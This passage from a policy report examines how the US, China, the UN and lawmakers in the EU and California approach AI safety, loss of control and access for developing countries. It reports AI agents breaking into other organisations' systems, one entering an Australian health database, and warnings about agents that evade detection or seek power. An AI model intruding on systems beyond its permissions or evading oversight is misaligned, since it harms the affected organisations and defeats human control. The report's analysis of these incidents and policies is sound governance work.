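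Kratsios replied that such worries did not justify a pause or a new global structure. Another possible reply is Vance's earlier suspicion of large companies that ask for regulation. It has some merit here, because Anthropic and OpenAI could meet demanding standards more easily than smaller rivals. Still, a company that only wanted to keep out competitors would have little reason to say publicly that its own product might escape control.

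Some officials within the administration also had doubts. The June order followed months of reported argument between officials who feared what advanced models could do in cyber attacks and those who wanted to avoid burdening developers, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026). Agencies also differed over Anthropic. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to remove the company from military work, while the NSA and other agencies kept working with it.

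Opposition in Congress has come from both parties. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal later proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced models. But other members are closer to the White House's position. A bipartisan draft from early June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state laws, according to Pillsbury (2026).

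States have passed their own AI laws in the meantime, and Trump has replied that one national policy is better than fifty. He signed an order to that effect in December 2025, and the Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms. Companies do benefit from a single set of rules, but Congress has not yet written a comprehensive one, so striking down a state law can leave a company with no rule at all on that subject. Trump's position is also in tension with Kratsios's message in New Delhi that AI governance "must be local".

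## China: development and security together, under the UN

In principle, China accepts the global governance of AI that the United States rejects. On 15 September 2026, a few days after several people in the American AI industry warned about the technology's direction, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that no country or company could solve the problem alone. He wanted the UN to play the main role and called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" (Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework*). Eight days later Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, presented the wider Chinese position to the Security Council.

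### The case for equal weight

Fu asked governments to give equal stress to development and security (发展与安全并重). The reasoning is that going without AI is also harmful. A country without access to capable models may have slower growth, worse medicine and weaker cyber defences, so a rule that makes AI safer by keeping it from poor countries shifts some of the harm onto them. Fu said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the state news agency Xinhua (新华社).

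Chinese leaders also say that nobody should own the technology. Premier Li Qiang warned of an AI "monopoly" in a July 2025 speech. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* describes the speech as a contrast with a few Western technology giants. A year later, Xi Jinping said that AI should not be a "solo performance" by one country (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*). Beijing argues that AI rules should be made at the UN because every state has a voice there. Norway and Finland start from a similar premise but also ask for tests and verification.

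The argument suits China's interests. American export controls keep the most advanced chips from Chinese companies, so China would gain more than almost any other country if such barriers ended. But many other governments have reason to share the complaint, especially since the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026. A bigger weakness is that "equal stress" doesn't establish which takes priority when development and security conflict. If testers found that a valuable Chinese model could evade oversight, a minister could cite the formula to justify either releasing the model or withholding it.

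### How the texts describe loss of control

China was talking about keeping AI under control before the Bletchley summit. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador Zhang Jun said the technology should not become a "runaway horse" (SCMP's *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’*). Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative that October. The wording of later texts varies considerably.

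| Text | Chinese wording | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | 始终处于人类控制之下 | always under human control |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, September 2024 | 不排除……与人类争夺控制权 | not ruling out that AI contends with humans for control |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | 安全可控 | safe (or secure) and controllable |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | 防范失控 | guard against loss of control |
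| Fu Cong at the Security Council, September 2026 | 人类始终掌握最终决策权 | humans always hold the final decision, said of military AI |

The Initiative treats human control as a goal for developers to pursue by making their systems more explainable and predictable. It does not describe how those systems might fail.

The most explicit account is in the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from National Technical Committee 260, which writes China's cybersecurity standards. It describes a future in which AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. The official English version calls this "a risk", but the Chinese wording is more cautious, since 不排除 means only that the committee does not rule it out. A year earlier, British government scientists had worded their view of an existential threat almost as cautiously.

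In version 2.0, the committee gave loss of control more prominence by making its prevention a governing principle and linking the risk to human survival. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the main changes as a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads the framework as showing how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk, including their growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models. Press coverage in September 2026 referred to a version 3.0. The framework is guidance, so developers are not legally required to follow it.

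The Action Plan's wording is harder to interpret. 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese technology policy has long used 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") for equipment that does not leave the country dependent on foreign suppliers. A government could therefore support "controllable" AI because it fears that a system could escape its operators' control, or because it fears that an American company could cut off its access. Version 2.0 uses 失控 ("loss of control"), which is much less ambiguous.

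Xinhua's Chinese report of Fu's speech does not contain the term 失控 (loss of control). Fu spoke of AI's "endogenous and derivative risks" (内生和衍生风险), terms that resemble the framework's categories of risk. A system that escapes control could fall under either category, and a specialist in Beijing would probably understand that, but a foreign diplomat would be unlikely to recognize a warning about loss of control. Fu's only clear statement about keeping humans in charge concerned weapons, which makes his speech milder than Guo's remarks the week before and much milder than the framework.

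Chinese state media do cover the subject. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gave most of its space to outside speakers at the meeting. It included Yoshua Bengio's warning about agents that act against instructions and try to evade detection, and Dario Amodei's about capabilities that advance faster than their developers can control them. Xinhua may have found these warnings easier to print because they were mostly about American systems.

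### What China asks for

China's first request is for capacity building, meaning help for poorer countries with training, technology and research. Its diplomats have organised a Group of Friends on the subject at the UN. In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2026) told the group in May that governance must keep pace with the technology. Most of the help China describes would spread the use of AI, and only a little would train people to test for dangerous abilities.

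Second, Fu encouraged countries to share source code and keep AI development open. That would make them less dependent on foreign suppliers, but the Carnegie Endowment notes that China's own experts worry about people abusing open models.

Third, China wants other countries to drop export barriers and exclusive clubs. In December 2024 Fu told the Security Council that China "firmly opposes discriminatory barriers" (Zhang (2024), in *China's envoy*). In 2026 he defended each country's right to choose its own AI products and criticised "small circles" (小圈子) that force states to pick sides. On safety, he argued that rival blocs would develop incompatible standards and systems, creating hidden dangers for everyone.

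He has a point about standards, since two blocs with different tests would struggle to compare results or agree on which models are dangerous. But chip controls are one of the few ways to limit who can train a frontier model, and China asks the United States to give them up without offering another limit in their place. American officials can reply that the controls reduce the number of developers who could lose control of a model, though they don't restrict American developers.

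The last request is for a UN framework that gives developing countries a larger say. Fu called the UN the "main channel" (主渠道) for global governance. In September 2025 the vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu welcomed the UN's new scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance (Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). Fu wants the framework to rest on broad consensus, which in practice lets any large country block a rule it dislikes. Russia went further at the September 2026 meeting. Its representative put human control of AI first but wanted each state to choose its own controls, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, another Xinhua report.

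Fu also wanted better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and tough action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. In Xinhua's account, he did not ask anyone to slow down, let inspectors in or stop at a capability threshold.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has put more diplomatic effort into creating the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) than into any of these safety measures. Li proposed it in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, as part of a plan for "open, inclusive and equitable" development and governance (China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025)). Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that November. No country formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

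Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. The founding countries included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and about a third were African. At least eight more countries joined at the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (央视新闻's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), from the state broadcaster). By November the total was 38. No G7 country is among the publicly named signatories.

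Chinese legislators ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026), making China the first member to do so. Three days later, Guo still spoke of preparations and of getting the body into real operation (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). WAICO therefore has a treaty, a headquarters city and a list of members, but no track record yet.

Its aims are broad. The agreement, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) summarises it, commits members to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The work planned for the first years is more specific (孙 and 周 (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*):

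1. **Capacity building.** Members will exchange policy ideas, train people and do joint research, so that developing countries benefit from AI.
2. **Matching supply and demand.** The organisation will connect countries that need AI with those that can provide it, and encourage shared open-source projects.
3. **Support for the UN.** Members will help to carry out the UN's Global Digital Compact and its development goals.

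According to the same report, membership will bring no "unnecessary" constraints (不必要的约束和限制) on a country's AI development and will not affect its dealings with third parties. That wording allows some constraints, but none of the planned work involves testing models, checking that members keep their promises or responding when a model becomes dangerous. Those are roughly the functions that Norway and Finland want for an international institution. A state could sensibly join both bodies because their work would be so different, and Kazakhstan, a founder of WAICO, has also signed the Call for Control.

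The organisation fits awkwardly with China's argument that rules belong at the UN. In its 2023 Initiative, China supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN framework, but Caixin Global (2026) describes WAICO as an independent body outside the UN system that reflects Beijing's ambition to lead on standards and infrastructure. UN secretary-general António Guterres nonetheless attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

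China probably went outside the UN partly for speed, since it could start the organisation without American consent. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Economic Daily (经济日报), said that cooperation on governance could not wait, that governance was fragmented, and that developing countries were badly under-represented. A Chinese-hosted body with no G7 members may improve representation, but it seems unlikely to make governance less fragmented.

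### Real concern or diplomacy?

Chinese officials may warn about losing control of AI because they fear it, or mainly because safety language helps them win over developing countries, weaken export controls and look more responsible than Washington.

The frameworks are the best evidence that the concern is real. In 2024 a committee of specialists wrote about AI that copies itself and competes with people for power, which most Western governments had not yet done in an official document. A year later the committee gave the danger greater weight. It also works closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, which keeps its influence over AI policy partly through the framework's annual updates, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. But the committee wrote the first version to implement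 Xi's Initiative and to promote consensus among governments and international organisations, so it had a foreign audience in mind too.

China's binding 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment from public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people. China therefore already has something the Call for Control asks for, compulsory checks before release. But it built these checks mostly to control content, and the measures clearly reflect the Communist Party's concern with what people read and say. They do not apply to a model that a company develops and uses internally without offering it to the Chinese public.

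Company practice is weak evidence for either reading. The three Chinese companies that missed the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks may have thought the Chinese government would not object. But they were also behind the leading American developers, who had more reason to plan for abilities their models were close to reaching. Some Western companies missed the deadline too. Some Chinese institutions have done more. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework that sets red lines for severe risks, including loss of control.

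China did not join the Call for Control, although the Call's central principle is close to the wording of Xi's own Initiative. Officials in Beijing may have objected to verification, or to an institution that convenes governments when a model crosses a threshold. Or they may have disliked joining a text that others had drafted, as Britain and France seem to have in September. China joined the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul ministers' agreement, so its past signings do little to explain its absence from the Call.

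Both readings are probably partly right. Chinese specialists seem worried about loss of control, and some of that worry has reached official policy, but diplomats prioritize access and China's standing among developing countries. Most of what they ask for would burden the United States more than China. Beijing's narrow October deal with Washington on AI incidents is a modest exception, because reporting an accident can embarrass either side.

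Domestic rules would be better evidence than another speech that China takes existential risk from AI seriously. Chinese regulators can already require companies to submit public chatbots for assessment. They could add tests for deception, self-replication and resistance to shutdown, and extend these tests to models that companies use only internally. They could do both without UN action or any easing of US export controls.

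## The UN and the states that put access and sovereignty beside safety

China wants countries to make AI rules at the UN, and many developing countries agree. The UN now has two bodies devoted to AI, but neither can make rules. The Security Council could, but the United States, China and Russia each have a veto there.

### How the UN bodies fit together

The General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the March resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for non-military use, and China led the July resolution, on helping poorer countries build the skills and infrastructure to use AI. Each country supported the other's resolution. This was easier because both are only recommendations and both treat AI largely as a tool for development.

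That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation in which they promised to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The Assembly set up both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which is not binding either, according to BISI's *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA*.

| Who | What they may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Its 40 experts assess the evidence and report each year | Makes no policy recommendations; has a three-year remit |
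| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society compare experience | Cannot make rules; has a mandate for only one more session |
| General Assembly | Creates bodies and recommends measures | Cannot force a state to act on AI |
| Security Council | Can bind all members when it finds a threat to international peace | Any of the five permanent members can veto a decision |
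| Secretary-General | Warns, proposes and brings states together | Has no authority over states or companies |

Yoshua Bengio chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. In their preliminary report of July 2026, the experts argued that policymakers need scientific evidence but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. But the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the Panel's work, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Their caution probably helps to keep rival governments reading the reports, but it also allows a government to accept every finding without acting on any of them.

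### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

Turning findings into policy is more the Dialogue's job. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum where all UN members met with companies, researchers and civil society. The agenda covered AI's opportunities, the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, safety, and human rights and oversight.

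Before the meeting, organisers spent six months consulting governments and others about priorities. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. Most UN members have no frontier developer to regulate, but nearly all have schools, hospitals and ministries that could use AI, so the ranking doesn't show that governments think the technology is safe.

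The session produced no binding rules. One of its more practical results was an improved online directory of the help that UN agencies offer on AI, with a new page for training and fellowships. An official from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, acknowledged that only 87 of 623 initiatives involved more than one UN body and that training was scarce compared with software tools and research papers, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The shortage of training is a problem for governments that mainly lack people who understand the technology.

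Experts who met later in July gave the Dialogue mixed reviews. Several saw a first real chance for developing countries to influence global AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract and the next steps unclear. The second session will be in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* reports that speakers expected the high-level ideas to "become operational" by then. The Dialogue will continue after that session only if member states agree to extend it.

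### What UN officials mean by "existential"

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has become more direct about the danger since 2023. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, he said AI's "creators themselves have warned" of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", in a speech the United Nations published. Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen also invoked the experts' authority that autumn. In September 2025 Guterres told the Council, "The window is closing to shape AI", according to UN News' *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (2025).

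A year later Guterres spoke for himself, naming runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats". Inequality is hardly an existential risk in the technical sense, since it threatens neither extinction nor, by itself, a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Guterres seems to use "existential" for anything grave enough to endanger the world's stability. This makes his list less precise, but it puts the main worry of AI executives beside that of many poorer governments, which is useful for an official who answers to both rich and poor states.

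On 16 September 2026 Guterres responded to Dario Amodei's proposal for companies and governments to coordinate a slowdown. He said the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", and wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to make contact, exchange information and agree on common guardrails. He made pacing conditional, saying governments should identify when more powerful systems need stronger safeguards or "additional measures", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026). This is close to a capability threshold, though he did not say what the measures would be or who would impose them. He also supported holding a summit on AI "at the right moment", but thought there was no time to prepare one for the General Assembly the following week.

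Volker Türk, the UN high commissioner for human rights, made more specific requests in an open letter on 14 September. He called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and said the race towards more powerful AI was creating "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives". UN News' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reported that he listed the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security as under threat. Türk treats both models that escape their developers and models that help to spread disinformation as human rights problems.

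Most of his requests were to the few states that host frontier companies. He asked them to verify what AI systems can do, and to make companies report serious incidents and check their products' effects on human rights. He also asked the United States and China to align their approaches. He did not want any company to decide on its own which dangers everyone else would have to live with.

Türk's approach has the advantage of relying partly on duties states already have. The United States, for example, has ratified the main treaty that protects the right to life, though China has only signed it. But the treaty does not specify which tests a model must pass, and Türk cannot compel any government to write them.

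Delegations raised AI in 128 of their 194 statements to the General Assembly that month, compared with only five statements four years earlier. The Center on International Cooperation cites the UN's summary, in which control, accountability and fair access were the prominent themes. The count is good evidence that governments are paying attention to AI, but a speaker who asked for cheaper computing power counts the same as one who feared extinction.

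### Why France took frontier AI to the Security Council

The Security Council had discussed AI before, at formal meetings that Britain convened in July 2023, the United States in December 2024 and South Korea in September 2025. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) also lists informal meetings on subjects such as disinformation. The Council discussed AI informally again earlier in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026). The meeting of 23 September was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control.

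France could put it on the agenda because it held the Council's presidency, which rotates monthly. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot explained why in an essay, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, although both companies had promised to make their models more secure. He added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every such incident.

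France also had to explain why a body concerned with war and peace should take up the issue. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. This argument about misuse suits the Council, which has long dealt with weapons proliferation, but the incidents that prompted the meeting were failures of control. An accident at one company is less obviously a threat to international peace. On the day of the meeting, however, the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Governments have a better reason to treat a failure as an international problem when an American company's system enters another state's computers.

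At the meeting, Barrot said that AI's capabilities must not outpace people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN and to build a global governance mechanism, according to 尚 and 谭.

### What the four briefers asked for

Bengio made the most demanding requests. Besides licensing for frontier AI, he wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He named misuse, concentrated power and loss of control as the three major threats. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," Stanciuc quotes him as saying.

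He is right that companies choose to race, but one that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor. If so, the case for licensing is stronger, since a licensing requirement can hold back all the companies in a country at once.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. This condition would be strict if someone other than OpenAI judged the evidence. He also asked for common standards to measure capabilities and risks, quick and accurate incident reports, and secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that he told the Council the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

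Amodei gave his proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons as an example of a narrow agreement every country could support. He also wanted verification, common tests, and a system for notifying governments of incidents that matter to global security.

Clément Delangue heads Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July. He wanted companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did, and suggested making this mandatory. He thought the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers have better systems than defenders, or a handful of companies and countries have better systems than everyone else. He warned against basing decisions on fear and science-fiction imagery, and recommended open-source AI to spread control more widely, Xinhua reported.

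Delangue's position was the closest of the four to that of many developing countries. It also suits his business, because Hugging Face hosts open models. His request for traces is still a good one, since outside investigators can learn little from a company's summary of its own accident.

All four wanted better information about incidents, and by early October the United States and China had a narrow deal on this. Nobody has shown that the meeting caused it, but incident reporting was probably the easiest request for the two powers to accept, because it does not require either to stop building anything.

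The meeting was a briefing, and nobody has reported a resolution or an agreed statement from it. Kratsios opposed new global structures there, so a binding decision would have faced an American veto. Barrot called the meeting the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI, which he said would take time but was irreversible. Calling it irreversible is optimistic, since the Council had already met on AI three times without making a rule.

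### "Capacity before compliance"

For many governments at the UN, a more immediate fear than extinction is that a few countries will both own the technology and write its rules. A speaker quoted in a United Nations transcript said that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were not meaningfully engaged in the main international talks on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries had a national AI strategy. Africa received 3% of the world's investment in data centres in 2024, and 5G networks covered 12% of its people in 2025, compared with 70% in Asia and the Pacific. The Panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

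In Geneva, Indonesia's communications minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance". She said governance had to go beyond managing risk, and that a single set of rules for everyone would be neither realistic nor fair.

The serious argument behind the slogan is that a government whose officials cannot examine a model can sign a safety agreement, but has to take other people's word for what the tests mean. Rules adopted before most countries have the expertise to examine models will mainly reflect the interests of those that do, and may be hard to change later. The nuclear precedent gives poorer countries some reason for suspicion. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them, in return for access to peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament that many of them think the nuclear powers have broken.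 An AI treaty that left the most capable models with the countries that now lead in AI could look to poorer countries like the same bargain.

Chad's minister also wanted cooperation that takes account of what each country can afford. This recalls the climate talks, where richer states accept heavier duties. Rwanda's minister complained that different rules in every market make it hard for African entrepreneurs to grow, and pointed to a declaration on AI that 49 African countries had adopted in Kigali in 2025. The Maldives asked the countries that hold frontier technology "to build it as a bridge, not as a wall". According to Digital Watch, Nepal had called at the 2025 General Assembly for predictable transfers of technology to the least developed countries.

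Larger developing countries say much the same. Narendra Modi told the Paris summit in February 2025 that governance also meant access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. At a summit in Rio de Janeiro that July, the leaders of Brazil, India, China, Russia and the other BRICS members issued a statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance and stressed digital sovereignty. China and India have quite different interests, but both would rather negotiate at the UN than adopt standards that a Western group has already written.

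Some richer countries share this worry. Germany and the Netherlands have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. Tanner and colleagues report that after the US government suspended Anthropic's models in June, many of its signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

The argument is stronger against some safety measures than others. Most rules for frontier developers would fall on a few companies in the United States and China, so Indonesia would have little to comply with. A compulsory test before a release in California might delay Indonesian users' access by a few weeks. But limits on who may buy chips, use a model or download its weights can exclude a country altogether. A government could therefore oppose those limits and still support strict testing.

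Poor countries also have their own reasons to want safe models. They tend to have fewer people to defend hospitals and banks against an AI-assisted attack, and less money to repair the damage. Liberia's UN ambassador, Lewis Brown, said that same week in September, "We must not allow the cost of today’s hesitation to become tomorrow’s catastrophe", according to ABC News.

### Russia's case for national controls

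Russia accepts that humans must control AI but rejects any outside authority over how they do it. In Geneva its delegation stressed sovereign equality, national laws, open-source models and access to AI without discrimination, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 2*. At the Security Council in September 2026, Russia's deputy ambassador asked for national controls and an inclusive, consensus-based dialogue between governments.

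The last condition would give companies and independent scientists a smaller role than they had in Geneva or at the Council. Many governments may like that, since voters did not elect Altman or Amodei. But the companies know the most about their own models, and a dialogue without them would depend on what they chose to tell their governments.

Kratsios reached a similar conclusion about national law, though Russia gives the UN a larger role. The position appeals to states that have seen Western countries write technical standards and expect everyone to follow them. Russia would also gain from a rule against discrimination because it faces Western restrictions on advanced chips.

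The main weakness of Russia's proposal is that an AI system can cause harm outside the country that controls it. Even excellent rules for Australian developers would not have prevented the intrusion into Australia's health database, because the agent belonged to an American company. National controls would protect other countries only if every state with a frontier developer had adequate ones, and the proposal offers no way to check whether they do.

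### Where access and safety meet

By signing the Call for Control, Kenya and South Africa asked for both compulsory testing and wider access to expertise. It makes sense for them to want both, because a health ministry that wants to buy a model and a security agency that fears it need much of the same knowledge, including how often the model fails and whether its safeguards work in local languages. Kenya already belongs to the international network of testing institutes, so its request to take part in this work is not new.

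Two signatures are modest evidence of a wider African position. Sierra Leone later joined the Paris Call, whose signatories, according to the text published by the Élysée, want AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". But more African governments helped to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which offers them technology without asking for tests. They might well join both kinds of body if the safety body also paid for training and equipment.

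Some proposals from Geneva could serve both purposes. Chile suggested an international network of sandboxes with common rules. In a sandbox, developers try out AI in a controlled setting under a regulator's supervision. Thailand offered to host tests of such arrangements. Officials would gain practice in overseeing AI, though supervising a flood-warning system would teach them little about a model that evades oversight. Germany announced a national institute to evaluate advanced AI and said it would work with international networks. A country without its own institute would benefit most if those networks trained its staff as well as sending it results.

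Indonesia's preference for "interoperability, not uniformity" is also compatible with an agreement. Countries can cooperate while having different laws on liability or privacy, but their incident reports are harder to compare without the shared definitions Bengio asked for. A workable compromise would be to agree on the definitions and let each parliament decide the penalties.

Guaranteed access is more difficult. In Geneva, Guterres called for "locked-in access" to AI for developing countries, presumably meaning access that a supplier could not withdraw at will. But the signatories of the Paris Call want developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model, and a hospital in Nairobi that used the model would lose the service whether the reason was safety or politics. An access agreement would need an exception for real emergencies, and the countries that depend on the model would want their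 own testers to judge whether an emergency was real.

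## How laws and bills define the danger

Legislators in the EU, California and a few other jurisdictions can bind the companies that build frontier models more easily than the UN can. To do so, they have to define the danger precisely enough for a court to apply the definition, and most have defined it in terms of harms far smaller than extinction.

### From extinction to fifty deaths

The United States has had a legal definition of existential risk since December 2022, when Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. The Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This is narrower than the definition most researchers use, because it leaves out permanent disempowerment.

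The Act required the secretary of homeland security and the head of the federal disaster agency to assess global catastrophic risks, including those from emerging technologies, but it puts no duty on AI developers. RAND, a research organisation, published the resulting assessment in 2024. Its researchers examined AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and noted that AI could amplify some of the other risks.

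Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed a duty on developers of models that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. One of its three examples was a model able to evade human control through deception. The order did not define the danger by a number of deaths. Its interim test was a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Trump has since revoked the order, but American legislators have continued to use the 10^26 threshold.

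California was the first state to pass a frontier AI law, known as SB 53, in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from a database of AI legislation, defines "catastrophic risk" with numbers. It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of three things:

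1. give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carry out a cyber attack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers most extinction scenarios, since they involve an event that kills more than 50 people. But it fits other existential risks badly. If people gradually handed their decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take back control, there might be no single incident and no deaths. A permanent tyranny that relied on AI could also fall outside the definition, particularly because the legislators excluded lawful activity by the federal government.

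The low threshold is practical because a prosecutor could prove 50 injuries or a billion dollars of damage in court, which would be impossible after human extinction. A company that has to guard against a disaster at the threshold will also need many of the same tests and controls that would help against a larger one.

Under California's SB 53, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million has to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also has to assess the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The leaders who signed the Call for Control asked only for testing before deployment, so California law was already stricter on this point.

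New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislative leaders. An amendment introduced in January 2026 made those changes law, and the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some of its key definitions match California's, but developers have much less time to report an incident than in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026, becoming the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

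### Europe's broader definition

Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because so many people use the models or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale" through the products that other companies build on the models. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss.

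The EU's definition of systemic risk, unlike California's, can cover gradual harm. If a model slowly made courts and ministries dependent on decisions nobody could check, European officials could call that a systemic risk without waiting for an incident. But nobody can say exactly where a "significant" effect begins, so a developer and the European Commission could disagree in good faith.

Recital 110 gives examples, though recitals only explain a law and guide judges, and create no duties of their own. The examples include weapons, cyber attacks, models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That last phrase comes word for word from the Bletchley Declaration. A non-binding political text therefore supplied some of the language of a statute, which is a point in favour of the summits.

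The Commission published the details in a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to analyse four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The drafters described loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it obeys the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

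The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge how firmly it will use them.

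The EU and California both largely let developers set their own risk thresholds. A Californian company chooses, in its framework, the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk. Signatories of the European Code similarly set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, though the Commission can challenge them. Ministers at the Seoul summit had promised to set such thresholds together, but neither the EU nor the Californian legislature has set them.

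### Bills before Congress

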